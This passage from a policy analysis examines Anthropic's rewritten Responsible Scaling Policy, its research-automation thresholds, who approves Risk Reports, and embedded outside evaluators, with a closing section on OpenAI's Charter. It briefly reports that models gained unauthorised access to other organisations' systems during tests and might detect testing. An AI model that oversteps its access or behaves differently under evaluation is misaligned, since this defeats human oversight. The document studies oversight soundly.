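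| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Only the first two can require a delay. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals before the first one applies, but it can end the delay as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. A pause also shrinks the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs a year to make its safeguards good enough, its rivals will catch up halfway through, and the duty to delay will lapse by then.

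The second commitment might then apply, but only if every competitor at that level could make a strong case for its own safety. If several labs are close together and one of them is reckless, neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay. The company said it was preparing for roughly this situation.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, which makes this information hard to get. A duty arises only when the evidence is "clear" or "strong", and Anthropic does not define either word. It also does not define "soon" or "significant lead".

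Anthropic is more likely to keep these commitments than the old pledge, because it gives up less by doing so. That does not settle whether matching one's rivals is a good strategy for the industry.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remains free to pause in other cases. The company now says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases outside Appendix A, but this wording does not oblige it to pause. Three more revisions followed by July, and the latest in Anthropic's public log is version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. The log's last entry is dated 14 August.

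### The argument for dropping the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that careful companies could then no longer do useful research on safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is close to Anthropic's founding justification, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and a company that believes this will find it hard to promise to leave.

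Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, according to Williams and Freund, because doing so would bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company relying on such judgement might be tempted to reach the convenient answer. However, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the model's risks, so the episode does not show that a pause was close.

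Karnofsky also argued that companies know too little to choose rigid commitments wisely. He thought things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required, but he saw no such will. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination.

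These arguments explain why Anthropic might not want to pause alone in a close race, but they explain less well what had changed since 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, and it had warned in the first RSP about a "race to the bottom". The change seems to be in its estimate of how many others would follow.

The argument from competition also assumes that a pause would not usefully influence anyone else. Williams and Freund accept that there is a collective action problem, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments or other companies to act. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it, though they recognise that the political environment made this difficult. A commenter, McInnis, made the same complaint to Karnofsky more sharply, saying that frontier developers help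 create political will and should not treat it as outside their control.

### What people thought they had been promised

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of the criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and so made it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. But he also thought that if Anthropic was not going to keep the old policy, it was right to announce the change before the policy required it to act.

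Oliver Habryka gave the most specific testimony, in a comment on Karnofsky's defence of the new policy. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He said they had also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders can't check them.

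A critic complained publicly that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions "are very clear", quoted the pledge, and called such criticism exceedingly lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the text stated the conditions for pausing, and had not claimed that they would never change. His reply can be read that way, since the critic had asked about clarity. But someone told that Anthropic "commits to pausing" would probably not have understood that the company might withdraw the commitment before it ever applied.

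The best corroboration comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3.0. He thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example but conceded the broader point, saying that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now held. He thought this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He also said Karnofsky had been consistent from the beginning, which suggests that people at or close to Anthropic understood the document differently.

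Thomas also said that staff could read preliminary discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Two months later, Anthropic published version 2.1, which still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Thomas did not think the company had made any formal decision by then, and firms often discuss changes they never adopt. But outsiders deciding how far to rely on the pledge would have wanted to know about the discussions.

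A lab can get much of the benefit of a promise before it has to keep it, so it matters who relied on Anthropic's pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment and expected that staff had sometimes used it against critics. He disputed the last accusation, saying the voluntary commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. None of this establishes that Anthropic planned to drop the pledge after benefiting from it, though time inconsistency does not require such a plan.

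Mowshowitz pointed out that almost nobody, including the harshest critics, wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that the company should abandon it, but he wanted people to hold it accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz saw anger over the withdrawal as the promise's enforcement mechanism, since nothing else penalized Anthropic for going back on it. He concluded that the RSP now contained only statements of intent, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and made a real sacrifice by doing so.

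Williams and Freund were more favourable. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because they thought Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because they studied the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and because they had always doubted that the company would pause. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge and invoke the exception for reckless rivals, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option, since the second would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't.

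This leaves out a fourth option, which was to keep the pledge as the default and write a better exception. The exception could have set a standard of evidence, required a period of notice, and had someone outside the company confirm that a rival was ahead and careless. The Nevada coal companies did something similar for the price of coal. It would have been harder for AI, because no outsider can easily inspect every competitor. Version 3.0 does contain one safeguard of this type. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report.

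### Did the wording permit the change?

The argument that Anthropic broke no promise relies on two claims, that the pledge was always conditional on what rivals did and that the company had always reserved the right to revise it. Whether the first claim is true depends on which version of the pledge is meant.

| Version | Promise to pause | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause or delay until safeguards are ready | Could loosen the promise only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
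| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Restrict or pause unless interim measures give equal assurance | Could loosen it if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | No general promise | Determines whether a duty to delay exists at all |

Williams and Freund correctly conclude from the footnote in version 2.0 that all the old commitments were "conditional in principle", but version 3.0 reversed the default for when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Suppose Anthropic is about to build a model it can't yet make safe and doesn't know how close its rivals are. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, it had to pause unless it concluded that a rival was passing the threshold without safeguards. Under version 3.0, it has no duty to pause unless it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind, or strong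 evidence that they are all careful. Mowshowitz makes the related point that Anthropic used to describe a rival's recklessness as an emergency and is now willing to cross a threshold first.

Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer paused while careless ones continued, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It did not justify the rewrite by saying that the old exception applied.

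The second claim is stronger. Every version let the board change any part of the policy after consulting the LTBT, without the trustees' agreement or a minimum notice period. Anthropic issued nine versions in less than three years. It appears to have followed its procedure in February 2026, apart from some small departures. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to update the public text before any change took effect, but it released version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. The new rule allows same-day publication. Anthropic had also promised to record the differences in a changelog, but the entry for its largest revision describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere.

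Although Anthropic had the right to amend its policy, anyone who had read only the first version had good reason to expect the pledge to last longer. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to be incremental, and it described a substantial loosening only as a response to an emergency. That language was gone from the amendment rule by version 2.0, so Anthropic did not contradict the text in force when it dropped the pledge sixteen months later.

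Karnofsky called the old promises "implied unilateral commitments", which understates them. In the 2023 document, Anthropic did write that its commitment to the safety levels "implies that we commit to pause", but "implies" there meant that the second commitment followed from the first. Elsewhere in the same document, the company explicitly committed to pausing.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model when the policy then in force required it to pause. In that sense, it did not break the pledge. It withdrew the pledge before a pause was required, through a procedure it had always reserved the right to use, and for a reason close to one it had rejected in 2023. People who read the pledge as a description of current policy have little to complain about. But Anthropic's own language had encouraged people to read it as a promise about what the company would do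 when stopping became expensive, and those who did so did not get what they were promised.

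## Who judges whether a condition has been met?

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and that the company has good enough evidence about its rivals. Since 2025 it has let outsiders check more of its reasoning, and some of them now work in its offices, but it has given none the power to stop a model.

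### Who signs off

Anthropic makes its main judgements about danger in its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The report and the internal comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its plans to develop or release models.

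The board and the LTBT ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. Amodei and the officer must promptly send them the report, the internal criticism and the decision, but need their approval only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the danger from other developers' models. Amodei and the officer also propose changes to the policy, including to the thresholds they apply, but the board must approve these changes after consulting the LTBT.

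The officer also decides how to interpret the policy and checks that major contracts are consistent with it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan and Amodei are co-founders and own shares in the company, and Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, by design.

Anthropic executives who own shares in the company may still judge correctly whether a condition has been met. They know its models better than almost anyone else, and a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares. But a delay would immediately reduce the company's sales, whereas a disaster might never happen and would mostly hurt other people.

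Anthropic can also use a model internally for some time before the public hears about its risks, because months pass between Risk Reports. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, however long it has already been using the model.

OpenAI gives its board a clearer power to intervene. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of the RSP, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Management appoints the advisory group. OpenAI pays its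 employees partly in equity, though Altman received no stake when the company restructured in October 2025.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework names no single decision-maker. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff prepare a response plan, which one or more internal councils review. Before a general release, an internal body must also accept the safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google pays many of its staff partly in Alphabet stock. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI needs agreement from anyone outside the company's own governance.

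### The threshold for automated AI research

The people who decide whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research must rely heavily on judgement. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as it would otherwise expect and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.

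It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, not from extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so their effective compute grows 9-fold. Fitting two such years into one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Compressing two years of progress into one is more demanding than doubling what researchers get done, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

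Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times.

| Version of the RSP | What a model had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Lower threshold: do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher threshold: dramatically speed up the scaling of AI |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and not merely researchers' productivity |
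| 3.4 (July 2026) | Speed up progress overall. Keeping up a pace that would otherwise have slowed is not enough |

Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 4 without AI's help, because the easy discoveries are gone. If AI tools keep the rate at 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without them. But the overall pace is the same as before, so under the July change Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It explained that progress in this case might well continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of AI rapidly improving itself.

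In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out the lower threshold, which concerns entry-level researchers. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes in detail the evidence behind such a judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 performed too well for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

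The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who chose it might have put the chance at 1% or 49%. Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

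METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. METR thought the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research.

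Two weeks after its February statement, Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold with the one about doubling progress. As Williams and Freund point out, it also dropped its commitment to write a detailed case about a model's risks if the model crossed the old threshold.

A sceptic could say these changes show Anthropic moving the threshold whenever a model gets close to it. Replacing an entry-level researcher is easier than doubling the pace of a whole field. In April Anthropic chose the more demanding of two possible meanings of "progress", and in July it excluded another case in which someone might have said that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in April that the new wording did not significantly change the policy's substance, though it acknowledged in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

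The changes may also be honest refinements. Anthropic published and explained them, and said that readers had found the February wording unclear. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also has less reason to avoid the threshold now, because crossing it no longer requires a pause in most situations. And parts of the current definition are easy to meet, since Anthropic need only "expect" the doubling, and it need only be "plausible" that automation is responsible.

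Later events support the more charitable reading of the April and July changes. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company trying to keep the threshold permanently out of reach would probably not have said this, although a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks. The February change is harder to defend as a refinement, because it removed a duty as well as rewording a test.

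### How fast was Anthropic moving?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

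METR then made its own estimate, after more than eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

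The threshold of 2 lies inside the confidence interval, so these data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's definition requires a baseline period without significant contributions from AI. If AI was already helping in 2025, progress without it would have been slower, and the true acceleration would be greater than METR's figure.

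METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. People with good access to the evidence can therefore disagree about whether the condition has been met, and the RSP leaves that decision to Anthropic.

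### When Anthropic must ask an outsider

Anthropic must get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report is "significantly redacted". This means that it leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the report's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

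External review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed the threshold, even though an outsider's opinion would be most useful in deciding whether it has. Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not used this power for the August report, and thought they should do so at least for the next one.

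Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trustees' approval. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, including the ways those tests can mislead. They and their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and their superiors, must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

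Reviewers see much more than the public does. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the material is sensitive. It may divide the report among several reviewers as long as at least one sees each part. It sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and may require this later.

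Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions, including whether any omitted material is important to a disagreement. They must not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

If a reviewer disagrees with Anthropic, the company does not have to delay a model, change its report or even publish a reply. Anthropic hopes that reviewers' judgements will carry weight with the public and its own employees, so a critical review works by embarrassing the company or by giving the board and the trustees a reason to act.

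### What reviews have changed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, though the policy did not require these reviews. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but not negligible.

METR issued two reviews of Anthropic's February Risk Report, one of the text as it stood and one that took account of expected corrections. In the second, METR dropped its complaint about a miscounted survey answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the count, but it kept its more serious complaints about the quality of the evidence. In March 2026 METR also reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to resemble the later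 version (METR, 2026).

The corrections are useful but modest. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in the 2025 pilot and with its conclusions on automated research in both 2026 Risk Reports, so these reviews don't show what Anthropic would do if a reviewer thought a model was too dangerous to release.

METR's freedom to publish has grown. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of the February Risk Report, though it made no redactions. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to let a company redact sensitive material but not block publication. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release in September, Anthropic could still edit METR's summary, though METR (2026) approved the final text.

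The older terms also applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic again redacted nothing. For the two documents that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

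METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a lab's best methods for automating research could speed up the race that Anthropic says it fears. But readers then have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says has several plausible readings.

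Reviews can also arrive late. Anthropic's report of 14 August covered its models as of 15 July. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. In those months, Anthropic had a new model ready for testing and went from telling the public it had not reached a factor of two to telling investors it might soon cross the threshold. A reviewer who reports that slowly can help people hold a lab to account, but can't tell the lab in time that it should pause.

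### Evaluators inside the company

One response is to put the evaluators inside the lab permanently. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and said Anthropic was committing to this on its own. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

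Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three good technical reasons for embedding outside evaluators in an AI company instead of testing only the finished model. A model may do harm inside the company before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

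On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

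Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that the safety of Anthropic's models "remains our responsibility". That is a reasonable position on liability, but it also means that Anthropic makes the decisions, with advice and reports from the evaluators.

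On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

An evaluator that works with several labs could help Anthropic find out whether the commitments that depend on its competitors apply. METR may be able to compare two labs that keep secrets from each other. It couldn't share those secrets, but both labs could in principle let it answer a narrow question, such as whether either is close to the threshold. Neither lab has announced such an arrangement.

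Others have proposed more systematic outside assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and report publicly on the results. Apollo warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed in January 2026 that auditors grade how much assurance they can give. At the lowest level, they would make a limited check of particular systems. At the highest, their audits could support an agreement between countries that do not trust each other.

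Apollo's approach would suit a promise to stop quite well. A lab could claim, for example, that its models have not doubled the pace of research, and publish in advance which measurements would prove the claim wrong. An evaluator would then have a definite claim to test, but couldn't make the lab pause unless the lab had agreed to be bound by the result.

### Can a guest be an independent judge?

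An evaluator who needs a lab's permission for access has a reason not to offend the lab. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to withdraw from judging Anthropic.

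Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on what matters most here, the evaluator's independence and power, because METR has only the access that Anthropic gives it. A bank can't send its supervisor home for writing an unwelcome report, and the supervisor's government agency can order the bank to change what it does.

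Money can compromise an auditor's judgment. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services, earning about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work in 2000. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to oversee auditors.

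Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Unlike Andersen, which Enron paid to audit it, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Losing that access would damage METR's work, but it would not reduce METR's income as losing Enron would have reduced the income of Andersen's Houston office.

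METR's conduct so far is also evidence of its independence. It called the evidence in one Risk Report inadequate, told the public how much Anthropic had redacted from another document, and contradicted the company on whether its July models might have crossed a threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have avoided at least the last of these. But none of this required Anthropic to give up a release, so it does not show what would happen to the relationship if METR said that a valuable model should not ship.

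Accenture earns money by helping other businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. If its evaluators at Faculty found Claude unsafe, the firm might lose some of those sales as well as Anthropic as a client. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who are financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on how separate Faculty's work is from the rest of the firm.

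An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these conflicts depend partly on how audits are set up. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as complying, and the factories reduced their pollution.

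AI labs could copy most of this. They could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators, with a second team repeating part of the work. Repeating the work would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure the same chimney again. To reassess research speed, the second team would need access to a lab's most closely guarded secrets. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to measure against and a regulator to receive their reports.

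### Staff as witnesses

Employees already have the access that outsiders need, and there are many more of them. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version was misleading. Until July 2026 it promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely, particularly as the company grew.

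Anthropic's system for reporting breaches is more detailed than the one it promised in 2023. Staff can report a suspected breach of the RSP anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026 the company also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which may help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

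Anthropic promises to investigate each reported breach promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports and must be told promptly about any proven breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public about such a breach, so outsiders can't conclude from its silence that nobody has reported one.

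About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover the substance of Anthropic's decisions, so it could establish that the chief executive and the officer had approved a Risk Report, but not whether they were right to approve it.

Employees can also speak publicly. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns about the company. This protection matters because until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, days before the heads of several labs called for a slowdown.

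But people who stay at the company usually own shares in it and must keep its secrets, and a reporting channel covers only breaches of the current policy. Staff who saw early discussions of replacing the old policy, for example, would have had no grounds to report them, because considering a change to the policy does not breach it.

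## Could anyone make OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing?

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it takes up a few lines of its Charter and comes with no procedure, whereas Anthropic's employees can at least compare their company's conduct with a long, detailed policy. Anyone who wanted OpenAI to keep its promise would have to show that such a rival had come close to AGI, and then find someone able and willing to make OpenAI comply.

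### Has a careful rival already come close?

In March 2026, critics argued that the condition for OpenAI to stop competing had already been met. They are right only if AGI is near, a rival is closer to it than OpenAI, and that rival is the kind of developer OpenAI promised to help.

The critics could easily argue that AGI was near, because Altman had said so. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, campaigners and former OpenAI employees, cites his prediction that AGI would probably arrive during the current US president's term. That term ends in January 2029, nearly three years after the critics made their argument, so the prediction does not meet the Charter's example of two years. Altman has since become more definite, and by September 2026 he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to a review of OpenAI's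 conduct since its restructuring by Not For Private Gain (2026).

But Altman was talking about OpenAI, and the Charter's example concerns another project's chance of "success", which could mean building AGI first or building it at all. Suppose that three careful labs each have a 30% chance of being first within the next two years. There is then a 90% chance that one of them will build AGI in that time, but no single lab has a better-than-even chance of being first. OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared such a crowded race. If success means building AGI at all, several labs can meet the condition at once, and OpenAI might have to stop competing with one that was no further ahead than itself.

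The words "before we do" are ambiguous too. They could mean that the rival must come close to building AGI before OpenAI comes close, or only before OpenAI builds it. Most people would probably assume the first meaning, which requires OpenAI to be behind. But the second, which could apply even when OpenAI was leading, would fit better with its stated worry about a race, since two labs can race whichever is ahead.

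OpenAI also did not say whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. The leading labs' stated missions are too similar to distinguish one lab's values from another's. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) sets Google DeepMind's aim to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" beside similar statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. If such statements are enough, all three labs count as value-aligned. But Lévesque concludes from the companies' conduct that they all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, which suggests that perhaps none of them should count.

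Anthropic has the best claim to be "safety-conscious", because it publishes so much about the risks of its own models. OpenAI could object that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and that its models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. However, the term seems to require only that a project take safety seriously, not that it have a clean record. OpenAI's own models did something similar in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain describes that incident as arguably the most serious of its kind.

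OpenAI's promise to stop competing covers only the project it would be assisting. For example, it could pool its staff and computers with Anthropic's and keep racing against Google and everyone else. There would be one fewer contender, but the remaining ones might not slow down.

The critics' case was arguable in March 2026 and is stronger now, because Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it might soon cross its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. But a lab can double the pace of research without being close to a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, especially if that includes physical work such as nursing and construction. OpenAI could also reply that it is ahead, and nobody outside the company has the right to rule on that.

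### The outside judge in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI has agreed to an outside judge before, in a contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate investor. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. At first, OpenAI's nonprofit board alone could decide whether that had happened. In October 2025, the companies renegotiated and agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, Fortune (2025) reported.

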